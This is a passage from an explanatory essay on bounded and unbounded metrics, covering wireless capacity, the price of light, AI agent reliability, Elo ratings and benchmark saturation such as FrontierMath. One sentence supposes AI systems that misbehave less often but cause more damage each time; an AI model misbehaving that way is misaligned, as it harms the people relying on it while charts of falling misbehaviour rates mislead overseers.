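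Suppose a base station has 20 million hertz of bandwidth and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise. Its capacity is 80 million bits a second. With four antennas at each end, it can in good conditions send four separate streams in the same band, for a total of 320 million bits a second if each stream keeps the same signal quality. If the operator covers the city with 100 such cells that all reuse the band, the total is 32 billion, though every link still obeys Shannon's limit.

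Most of the increase in Wi-Fi's theoretical top speed has come from more antennas and bandwidth. That speed rose from 54 million bits a second in 1999 to 9.6 billion with Wi-Fi 6 two decades later, a factor of 178. Channels eight times as wide and eight simultaneous streams instead of one account for a factor of 64, and everything else, including finer signalling, accounts for a factor of 2.8. Real connections are slower, and Andrews and colleagues note that the finest signalling modes seldom work outside ideal conditions.

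For mobile networks, the largest factor was smaller cells. *Femtocell Networks* (2008) splits a million-fold gain in wireless capacity since 1957 as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Wider range of frequencies | 25 |
| Dividing those frequencies into smaller slices | 5 |
| Better modulation, the way a signal represents bits | 5 |
| Smaller cells and shorter distances | 1,600 |

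*PHY Research Is Sick but Curable* (2019) gives a similar split and credits communication theory with no more than a tenfold gain. Both papers start from an observation by the mobile-phone pioneer Martin Cooper, and the 2019 paper presents its split as speculation. The exact factors are unreliable, but 1,600 is so much larger than 5 that even large errors would not change which factor is greater.

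Shrinking the cells works because it leaves each station with fewer phones to serve without lowering the ratio of signal to interference. In a common model of a city, a signal becomes 16 times weaker each time the distance doubles. If an operator halves the width of every cell, a phone receives both its own station and the interfering stations nearby 16 times more strongly, so the ratio stays the same. Each station then has only a quarter as many phones to serve, and in this model the operator could go on splitting cells forever.

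Andrews and colleagues argue that the model fails at short range, where fewer obstacles block the signal and it may weaken only fourfold when the distance doubles. If an interfering station is three times as far away as the phone's own, its signal arrives 81 times weaker under the city rule, but only 9 times weaker under the short-range rule. Once cells are small enough for neighbouring stations to be at short range too, interference gets worse with every station added. In one of their examples, signal quality peaked at 10 to 20 stations per square kilometre, which isn't particularly dense for a city.

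The total can keep growing past that point, since more links can make up for the lower quality of each. Andrews and colleagues concede that, in practice, adding stations has nearly always increased network capacity. They still expect a plateau eventually, well before operators run out of places to put the equipment.

### The price of light

In lighting, the bounded metric did most of the work.

Engineers rate lamps in *lumens* per watt. A lumen is a unit of light weighted by how bright it looks to the human eye, which is most sensitive to green. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, calculates that a white lamp could produce at most 250 to 370 lumens per watt, even if it wasted no energy as heat. The range is wide because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as white. A lamp scores higher if it leaves out the deep red and violet light that the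 eye barely sees, but leaving out too much spoils the colour.

Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists historical values from the economist William Nordhaus. The last row is for a good present-day bulb, and the right-hand column shows Murphy's upper figure of 370 divided by each value.

| Light source | Lumens per watt | Largest possible further gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 | 3,700 times |
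| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 | 1,500 times |
| Electric bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 140 times |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 14.2 | 26 times |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 | 5.4 times |
| Very efficient LED bulb | 210 | 1.8 times |

Nordhaus wanted to know what people had paid for light itself, rather than for candles, oil and bulbs. For the oldest technologies he took his own measurements. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts how he burned nine kilograms of wood and measured the light with a meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. He estimated that a prehistoric household had to work 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, a little more than a 60-watt filament bulb gives in an hour. By 1800 the same amount of light took a little over five hours of work, and by 1992 it took less than half a second.

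Ordinary price statistics had missed almost all of this because they tracked the prices of lamps and fuel, so a new kind of lamp that gave far more light for the money hardly affected them. Nordhaus calculates in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994) that the statistics had overstated the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century.

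Later work on Britain confirms how far the price of light fell. *Seven centuries of energy services*, by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, finds that light in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and that total consumption was 25,000 times higher. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* uses a newer series, in which a million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both at 2000 prices.

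Most of the fall in the price of light came from gains in lighting efficiency, which is now close to its ceiling. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, fuel and electricity became about ten times cheaper between 1300 and 2000, while lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient. The price could keep falling for so long because early lamps were so inefficient. A good LED bulb can improve by a factor of 1.8 at most, so any further large fall must come from cheaper electricity and cheaper bulbs. Two centuries of steady improvement are therefore weak evidence that the next century will look the same, even though nobody has found a minimum price for light.

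### Two speeds that stopped rising

Airliner speed and processor speed have no maximum anywhere near their present values. Both rose quickly for decades and then nearly stopped.

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900, the same as a Boeing 787 today. Close to the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 kilometres an hour at cruising height, shock waves form on the wings and drag rises steeply. Engineers still built a faster airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers at more than 2,100 kilometres an hour from 1976 to 2003. But it had only about 100 seats, burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and made a sonic boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Only two airlines bought Concorde, and most travellers preferred to fly more slowly for less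 money.

Air travel has changed in ways that a chart of cruising speed would not show. Passenger numbers kept growing, from about 310 million in 1970 to more than 4 billion a year, and new jets burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as those of the late 1960s.

A processor works in steps, and its *clock frequency* is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's first processor ran at 740,000 steps a second in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, about 5,000 times as many. Over that period, the frequency doubled every 2.7 years on average. The fastest desktop processor on sale in 2024 reached 6.2 billion in short bursts, but it would have passed 600 billion if the earlier pace had continued.

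Heat was the reason. The power that a chip turns into heat depends mainly on three things:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

*Capacitance* is the electric charge a chip's circuits have to move for each volt. For decades, each new generation of smaller transistors had less capacitance and needed a lower voltage, so manufacturers could raise the frequency without making the chip hotter. By about 2005 they could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Higher frequencies also tend to need higher voltages. If the voltage has to rise in proportion, doubling the frequency multiplies the heat by eight. A few buyers will pay for exotic cooling, but most want a quiet laptop or a phone whose battery lasts all day.

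Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which kept rising, so Andrews and colleagues are too broad when they describe this moment as a plateau in Moore's law. The last Pentium 4s of 2004 had about 125 million transistors, while a leading AI processor of 2024 had 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to do many calculations side by side, so programs whose work could be divided kept getting much faster, while those that had to run one step at a time gained far less.

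### Three classes of metric

The cases suggest sorting metrics by what is known about their limits.

| Class | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded by definition | Share of sunlight that a panel converts | 100% |
| Bounded by nature, far away | Speed of an aircraft | Speed of light, 1.2 million times that of an airliner |
| Bounded by nature, far away | Solar electricity generated on Earth | Sunlight reaching the planet, enough for about 100,000 times today's output |
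| No known bound | Light that an hour's work can buy | Nobody has derived one |
| No known bound | Length of task that an AI agent can finish | Nobody has derived one |

A natural limit can also be close, as it is for lumens per watt. A forecaster should treat such a metric much like a score out of a hundred.

A distant limit can matter sooner than it seems, because growth by a factor of 100,000 takes only about 17 doublings. The world's solar capacity grew by 30% in 2025, and at that rate it would use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, including the oceans, in roughly 44 years. Something else will slow the growth long before then, perhaps a lack of demand for so much electricity at noon.

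How far a technology is from its limit doesn't predict how much more it will improve. An airliner's speed could double twenty times before it reached the speed of light, but today's airliners are no faster than those of 1958. To forecast growth in an open-ended quantity, you also need to know what the next doubling would cost and who would pay for it.

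## Converting a bounded score into an unbounded one

A courier who delivers 99% of parcels on time can gain only one more percentage point. The same record can be written as one late parcel in a hundred, which could improve to one in a thousand, one in a million and so on without limit. Converting a success rate this way requires no new data, and a curve that was flattening on one scale may become a straight line or turn sharply upwards on another.

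### Nines and odds

The *error rate* is the share of attempts that fail, so for a success rate *p* it equals 1 − *p*. Two common conversions use it:

nines of reliability = log₁₀(1 ÷ error rate)

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Nines count the tenfold cuts in the error rate. Odds are the number of successes for each failure.

| Success rate | Error rate | Nines | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 |
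| 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 999 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9,999 |

Going down the table, the success rate rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09. Each gain adds exactly one nine and multiplies the odds of success by about ten. Both conversions preserve order, so all three scales rank systems identically, but which improvement is larger depends on the scale.

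Nines and odds can differ in how they compare the same two gains. If a system improves from 1% to 10%, its odds rise elevenfold, just as they do from 90% to 99%. In nines, the first improvement is only from 0.004 to 0.046, while the second is from 1 to 2. The measured size of a gain therefore depends on which unbounded scale is used.

Converting a score can't make it more precise. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 99 converts to two nines, and a perfect score converts to infinitely many because the measured error rate is zero. Yet a system with a true error rate of 3% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Measuring four nines takes tens of thousands of attempts, and a few mistakes in the answer key can greatly change the result.

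### How reliability becomes length

Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, every step has to be right, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others. The chance of finishing the task is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. At 99% per step, the chance is 98% for two steps, 90% for ten and 50% for 69. To find the longest task that the system finishes with probability *q*, set the two equal and solve for *n*:

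*p*ⁿ = *q*, so *n* = ln *q* ÷ ln *p*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the approximate number of steps for three values of *q*.

| Success per step | Task finished 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 | Less than one |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each extra nine in per-step accuracy multiplies the length of task a system can finish half the time by about ten, because the system can take ten times as many steps before making the same number of errors. The 9-point gain from 90% to 99% adds about 62 steps to that length, and the 0.09-point gain from 99.9% to 99.99% adds more than 6,000.

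### All-or-nothing scores

The same formula can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Take a model that has to write out a ten-digit account number, where one wrong digit makes the whole number useless. As its accuracy on each digit rises in equal steps, the share of fully correct numbers behaves very differently:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole number correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
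| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

In the early 2020s, AI researchers reported that some abilities, such as arithmetic with long numbers, seemed to appear abruptly once models reached a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. The same models improved smoothly under a rule that gave partial credit.

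The jump still matters despite their argument. A bank that needs complete account numbers gets little from a model that gets 70% of digits right and a lot from one that gets 99% right. But the jump is a poor reason to think that something abrupt happened inside the model.

Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to how much training compute reliability requires. They start from the reducible loss *L*, which is the pretraining loss minus the part that even a perfect predictor would have. A model produces the right token with probability of about *e*^(−*L*), so if tokens are treated as independent, it gets all *T* tokens of an answer right with probability of about *e*^(−*LT*). When errors are rare, the error rate is close to *L* × *T*, so halving it means halving *L*. That would take about 90 times as much training compute under a well-known estimate of how loss falls with compute.

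By the same rule, a whole extra nine would take about three million times as much compute. That figure assumes that developers only scale up pretraining, but in practice they also improve their methods. It still shows that progress on a scale with no maximum can require enormous increases in compute.

### Adding numbers until something goes wrong

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the step formula to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially. Accuracy per step has to rise only from 98.92% to 99.46% for the 50% length to double from 64 steps to 128, and then to 99.73% for it to double again to 256. Each doubling needs about half the accuracy gain of the previous one.

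They then measured how long models could keep going at a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

The first experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, answering directly without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken about 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, a difference that a single-turn test would barely have shown.

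The models became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even on easy sums. Very large models were also affected, but Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were not, even when every earlier total was wrong.

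A second experiment gave each model the whole list of additions in one turn and measured the longest list the model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the accuracy per step that would produce each length, calculated by inverting the step formula.

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
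| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The best and worst of these models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in the last column and by a factor of 18 in the middle one. The implied accuracies are rough, since the first experiment showed that accuracy per step isn't constant. A long sum is also an unusually simple task, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

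### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to METR's tests of AI agents. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long people took to do it. It then estimated the task length at which each agent would succeed half the time.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in the minutes that a person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent would have a half-life:

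chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a half-life of eight hours, it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is one explanation for why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work.

The formula also converts a half-life into the task length for any other success rate.

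| Success rate required | Task length as a share of the half-life | With a half-life of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 73 minutes |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 42 seconds |

METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the study, could complete 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Its 80% length was therefore about a quarter of its 50% length, whereas the formula gives a third. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. If lengths doubled every seven months, the pace METR reported at the time, the 99% length would reach any given value about four years after the 50% length did.

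People fit the formula less well. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the group mixed people of different ability.

### Where the simple formula fails

The step formula assumes that all steps are equally risky and independent of each other, and that any error is fatal. Each of these assumptions can be false, and the violations don't all bias the result in the same direction.

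Errors can become more likely as a task gets longer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models repetitive problems with a single right answer, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, or adding long numbers. They rejected a constant error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high on short problems and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

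A made-up example in the same mathematical form shows how wrong a prediction from a short test can be. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.01% in a one-step problem and grows by 3% with each additional step in the problem. A 50-step problem then succeeds 98% of the time, and a 200-step problem succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. Assuming that the error rate stayed at its 50-step level would give a prediction of 92% for the 200-step problem. Hou and colleagues found growth rates between 0.3% and 10%, although several other curves fitted their data about as well.

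The success rate might fall more slowly than the formula predicts if only a few steps matter. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a long text depends on a few key decisions and that the words between them are easy. If a thousand-step task has ten key decisions at 99% each and the other steps are practically certain, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If all thousand steps were at 99%, it would almost never succeed. Arbuzov and colleagues based their argument on other people's results and did not fit it to their own measurements, so it is only a reasonable hypothesis.

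### A million steps without an error

Errors also matter much less if the system can catch them before they spread. The best demonstration so far is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

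Their system worked as follows:

1. It made a fresh request to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every single move. The request contained the rules of a winning strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of a confused model.
3. It kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other, and then made that move.

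The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the winner of a vote with a required lead of *k* is right with probability

*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

This is simpler to express in odds. The vote raises the odds of being right to the power *k*, so a lead of three roughly triples the number of nines in the model's accuracy. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has odds of 999 to one, which a vote with a lead of three raises to almost a billion to one. Over a million moves, the chance of failure is then about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand moves.

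The lead the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a much longer task requires only slightly more votes per step. This makes long tasks practical by the same method that error-correcting codes use on a noisy radio link.

Voting works only if different attempts make different mistakes. In the Hanoi experiment they mostly did, though one awkward move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had also supplied the strategy and cut the task into tiny steps, each with one right answer. Few jobs are set up this way. Majority voting brought only marginal improvements in Sinha and colleagues' adding task.

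### Do failures become rarer as a task goes on?

In early 2026, Ord abandoned the constant failure rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a new analysis of METR's data that uses a more flexible curve:

chance of success = *e*^(−(task length ÷ *s*)ᵏ)

Here *s* sets the overall scale, and *k* (not the *k* that stands for the lead in a vote) describes how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls when *k* is smaller. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

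The change hardly affects tasks near the 50% length, but it greatly affects the task lengths at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% length of eight hours, a *k* of 0.6 cuts the 99% length from 7 minutes to about 25 seconds. METR uses a third curve, which fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it makes the 99% length twenty times as long as this curve does. Ord therefore calls the 99% lengths "deeply uncertain".

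Even the finding that failures become rarer may be an illusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that METR's curve compares different tasks, some harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It would complete 75% of all 10-minute tasks and 62% of all 20-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 56% for the 20-minute tasks, so the rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

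Zhao tried to get around this by using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. In one of METR's two data releases, all five leading agents were more likely to succeed on both runs than on one task of twice the length, which is evidence that their failure rate doesn't fall as they work. In the newer release, the result disappeared when Zhao analysed tasks with measured human times separately from tasks with estimated ones. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give agents the same task at several lengths.

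Converting a success rate to nines or odds takes only arithmetic, but converting it to a task length requires a theory of how agents fail. So does using the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time to estimate the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time. Nobody yet has a reliable theory of this kind.

### Win rates, strength and Elo

Games offer a cleaner case, because winning is usually the whole point. The share of games that a player wins against some opponent is a bounded metric. The *Bradley–Terry model* converts it into an unbounded one by giving each player a strength:

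chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Fogelson and colleagues relay a helpful analogy in which each player holds a number of lottery tickets equal to their strength, and a single draw decides the game. If A has ten times as many tickets as B, A's odds of winning are ten to one.

The *Elo rating*, familiar from chess, is the same strength on a logarithmic scale:

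Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(strength of A ÷ strength of B)

In a game without draws, a lead of 400 Elo points means tenfold odds of winning. A program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year would reach those odds after four years.

| Year | Elo lead | Strength relative to the opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
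| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The same improvement plots as a straight line in Elo, an exponential curve in strength and a flattening curve in games won. A newspaper could accurately report steady, explosive or slowing progress, depending on which measure it used.

Bradley–Terry strength is measured on a ratio scale, so one player can be twice as strong as another, meaning they have twice the odds of beating any given opponent. Elo is only an interval scale, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as strong as one rated 1,400. Under the Elo formula, that 1,400-point gap means odds of more than 3,000 to one.

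The formulas for these scales have no maximum, but perfect play may limit how strong a player can become. Measurement also becomes harder as a player improves. In year 12 the program loses only one game in a thousand to its old opponent, so finding out whether it is still improving takes either a huge number of games or a stronger opponent.

### Which scale is right?

Fogelson and colleagues answer that the right metric reflects how much an improvement is worth to the person using the system. Suppose their two software engineers use an agent whose accuracy per step rises from 99.9% to 99.99%. The first engineer checks the code at regular intervals. If the checks come after every ten steps, the share of stretches without errors rises from 99% to 99.9%, a welcome gain that hardly changes the working day. The second engineer hands over whole tasks, and the longest task that the agent has an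 even chance of completing grows from 693 steps to 6,931.

People can move from one group to the other. With only one bad stretch in a thousand, the first engineer may decide that checking every ten steps wastes time and start checking every hundred. Longer error-free runs then save that engineer time. The value of reliability depends partly on how people organise their work, and they reorganise it as reliability improves.

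The harm from each failure can also change. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of AI systems that misbehave less often but can do more damage when they do. If the rate of misbehaviour halves every year while the damage from each case triples, the expected damage grows by 50% every year, even though a chart of the misbehaviour rate would make the problem look nearly solved.

A more sceptical view is that no scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals. Nines measure failures, Elo measures winning odds and task length is measured in hours. Each is a sound measure of something, but nobody knows how to convert any of them into capability. If capability were proportional to task length, doubling the length of task an agent can complete would add as much capability as all previous progress in AI. If it were proportional to the logarithm of task length, every doubling would add the same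 amount. The test results would be identical in both cases, so they can't show which is correct.

An autopilot that lands 10,000 aircraft a day would fail 100 times a day at 99% reliability, ten times at 99.9% and once at 99.99%. The ordinary percentage is the right scale for measuring failures avoided, and the early gains are by far the largest. But no airline would use any of these autopilots. If the regulator requires fewer than one failure in a billion landings, almost all the value to the airline comes from the ninth nine of reliability, and none from the first eight.

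Nines are still useful here because they show how far a system is from the required standard. An autopilot at 99% has only two of the nine nines it needs, but the percentage makes it look nearly finished. The number of nines is not proportional to value, though. The autopilot's value to the airline stays close to zero until it meets the required standard and then jumps, much like the score for complete account numbers.

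In scientific discovery, by contrast, the number of attempts needed for a success can matter most. Suppose an AI system searches for a proof of a theorem, and a computer can check each attempt with very little computation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average.

| Improvement in success rate | Attempts needed, before and after | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|
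| 0.01% to 0.1% | 10,000 to 1,000 | 0.0004 |
| 90% to 99.9% | 1.11 to 1.001 | 2 |

The first improvement cuts the number of attempts needed per proof by 90%, which could make a hopeless project practical. The second saves about one attempt in ten. Yet the number of nines barely changes with the first improvement and rises sharply with the second. Odds reflect the first improvement better, since they rise tenfold, but they rise more than a hundredfold with the second.

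This works only because checking an attempt takes little effort. If each attempt were a new drug, even an improvement from 50% to 90% would be very valuable, because every failure would waste years of trials.

Fogelson and colleagues are right that the user's purpose can determine the scale for a single job. Crashes per billion landings and attempts per proof are both scales with meaningful intervals. But the sceptics are right about capability in general, because no single conversion suits every job. The same two extra nines can be worthless to an airline, worth about a tenth of the budget to a mathematician and worth a hundredfold increase in task length to an engineer. Anyone who says that AI capability has doubled, or that its growth has slowed, therefore has to specify the job.

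## Benchmark accuracy as a bounded measure

AI companies usually announce a new model with a list of benchmark scores. These scores run from 0 to 100%, so if successive models go from failing nearly every question on a benchmark to answering nearly every one correctly, a chart of their scores has to be flat at both ends. The curve usually looks like a stretched S.

### Where the S-curve comes from

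Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The S-curve follows from the earlier formula of Fogelson and colleagues, in which a model with a reducible loss of *L* gets all *T* tokens of an answer right with a probability of about *e*^(−*LT*). They combine it with the rule that the loss falls as a power of compute:

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is compute, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Multiplying compute by a given factor always divides the loss by the same amount, so every 90-fold increase halves it. Putting the two formulas together gives:

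accuracy ≈ *e*^(−*A* × *T* × *C*^(−α))

The table shows a model that starts with *L* × *T* equal to 8. Each row has 90 times the compute of the previous one, so the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

| Times compute has grown 90-fold | *L* × *T* | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.03% | |
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 36.8% | 23.3 |
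| 4 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 23.9 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 17.2 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 88.2% | 10.4 |
| 7 | 0.0625 | 93.9% | 5.7 |

The loss halves in every row, but the accuracy gains rise and then fall. At first the model makes so many mistakes that it still fails almost every question after its loss halves. By the end it has few mistakes left to remove. The curve is steepest where *L* × *T* equals 1, at an accuracy of about 37%.

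Compute here means *effective compute*, which also counts improvements in training methods. A method that gets the same result from half the arithmetic counts as a doubling of effective compute. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, moving from each row of the table to the next takes the same length of time, so a chart of scores against dates has the same S shape.

The derivation is idealised because it treats tokens as independent and ignores lucky guesses. Random guessing would score about 25% on a test with four options per question. Researchers still find S-curves in practice. Fogelson and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who fitted them to scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of questions.

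### Easy and hard questions

The formula applies when all questions are equally difficult. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its score is the average of many S-curves that start to climb at different times. The score rises quickly if the questions are similar in difficulty and gradually if their difficulty varies widely.

An uneven mix can even produce a plateau in the middle. Take a test in which half the questions need short answers and the other half need answers 256 times as long. If *L* × *T* starts at 4 for the short answers and the loss keeps halving, the formula gives these scores, in per cent:

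1, 7, 18, 30, 39, 44, 47, 48, 50, 56, 68, 80, 89

The model improved at the same rate throughout. Its scores rose slowly from 44 to 50 because it had finished the easy half of the test and hadn't yet begun to solve the hard half. Somebody who saw only those scores might conclude that AI had stalled, and the later scores would then look like a breakthrough.

Seeing the mix in a real test requires results for each question, but most announcements give only the average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* presents question-level results for a test of expert knowledge in a grid, with a row for each of 19 models and a column for each of 1,792 questions, sorted by difficulty. However, 61% of the cells are still empty.

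### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues built an index of saturation that compares the best score on a benchmark with the fifth-best:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ uncertainty of the difference

saturation index = *e*^(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when the index reaches 0.7 and "very high" when it reaches 0.9.

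The uncertainty is smaller on longer tests, where luck matters less. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately weaken this effect by using the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Otherwise, they argue, a few enormous benchmarks would get tiny uncertainties and look unsaturated because of their size alone. If the best model on such a test scores 90% and the fifth-best 80%, the uncertainty is 5 points, *R* is 2 and the index is about 0.02. If the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.82, which is high.

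Most of the study's 60 benchmarks came from the reports that major AI developers publish with their models. Of the 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on the square root. If all 10,000 questions were counted, the uncertainty in the second example would be less than half a point, so a 2-point gap would clearly be real and the index would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

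It also tested several popular ideas for keeping a benchmark useful for longer. One is to keep the questions private, so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

Another idea is to make models write out an answer instead of choosing from a list. This comparison was much fairer because it covered 31 open-ended and 28 multiple-choice benchmarks of similar age. Again there was no meaningful difference. This makes sense because the score still can't exceed 100%, even if a written answer may be harder to guess.

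Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, though this is partly because the formula assigns them a smaller uncertainty. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because leading models had become hard to tell apart on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its original problems, which ranged from very hard undergraduate level to early doctoral research. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems.

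Models improved quickly, so in July 2025 Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4. The Chinese journalist henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that most of Tier 4's 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each did a few weeks of research and condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades, but AI solved them in 14 months.

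| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The jump from 38% to 83% partly reflects a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Before the update, a model might have received no credit for correctly solving a faulty problem.

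OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* puts the number at 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version. If OpenAI had trained its models on those 28, they should have scored better on them than on the other 20. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't, although the difference could be due to chance.

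The S-curve formula roughly matches the shape of this history but not its speed. Under the formula, a model would have to cut its loss by a factor of about 120 to go from 5% to 97.6%. If each halving takes 90 times as much compute, this would require tens of trillions of times as much compute, far more than anyone added in 14 months. The formula describes a model that answers directly, whereas these models reason at length, run programs and check their work first.

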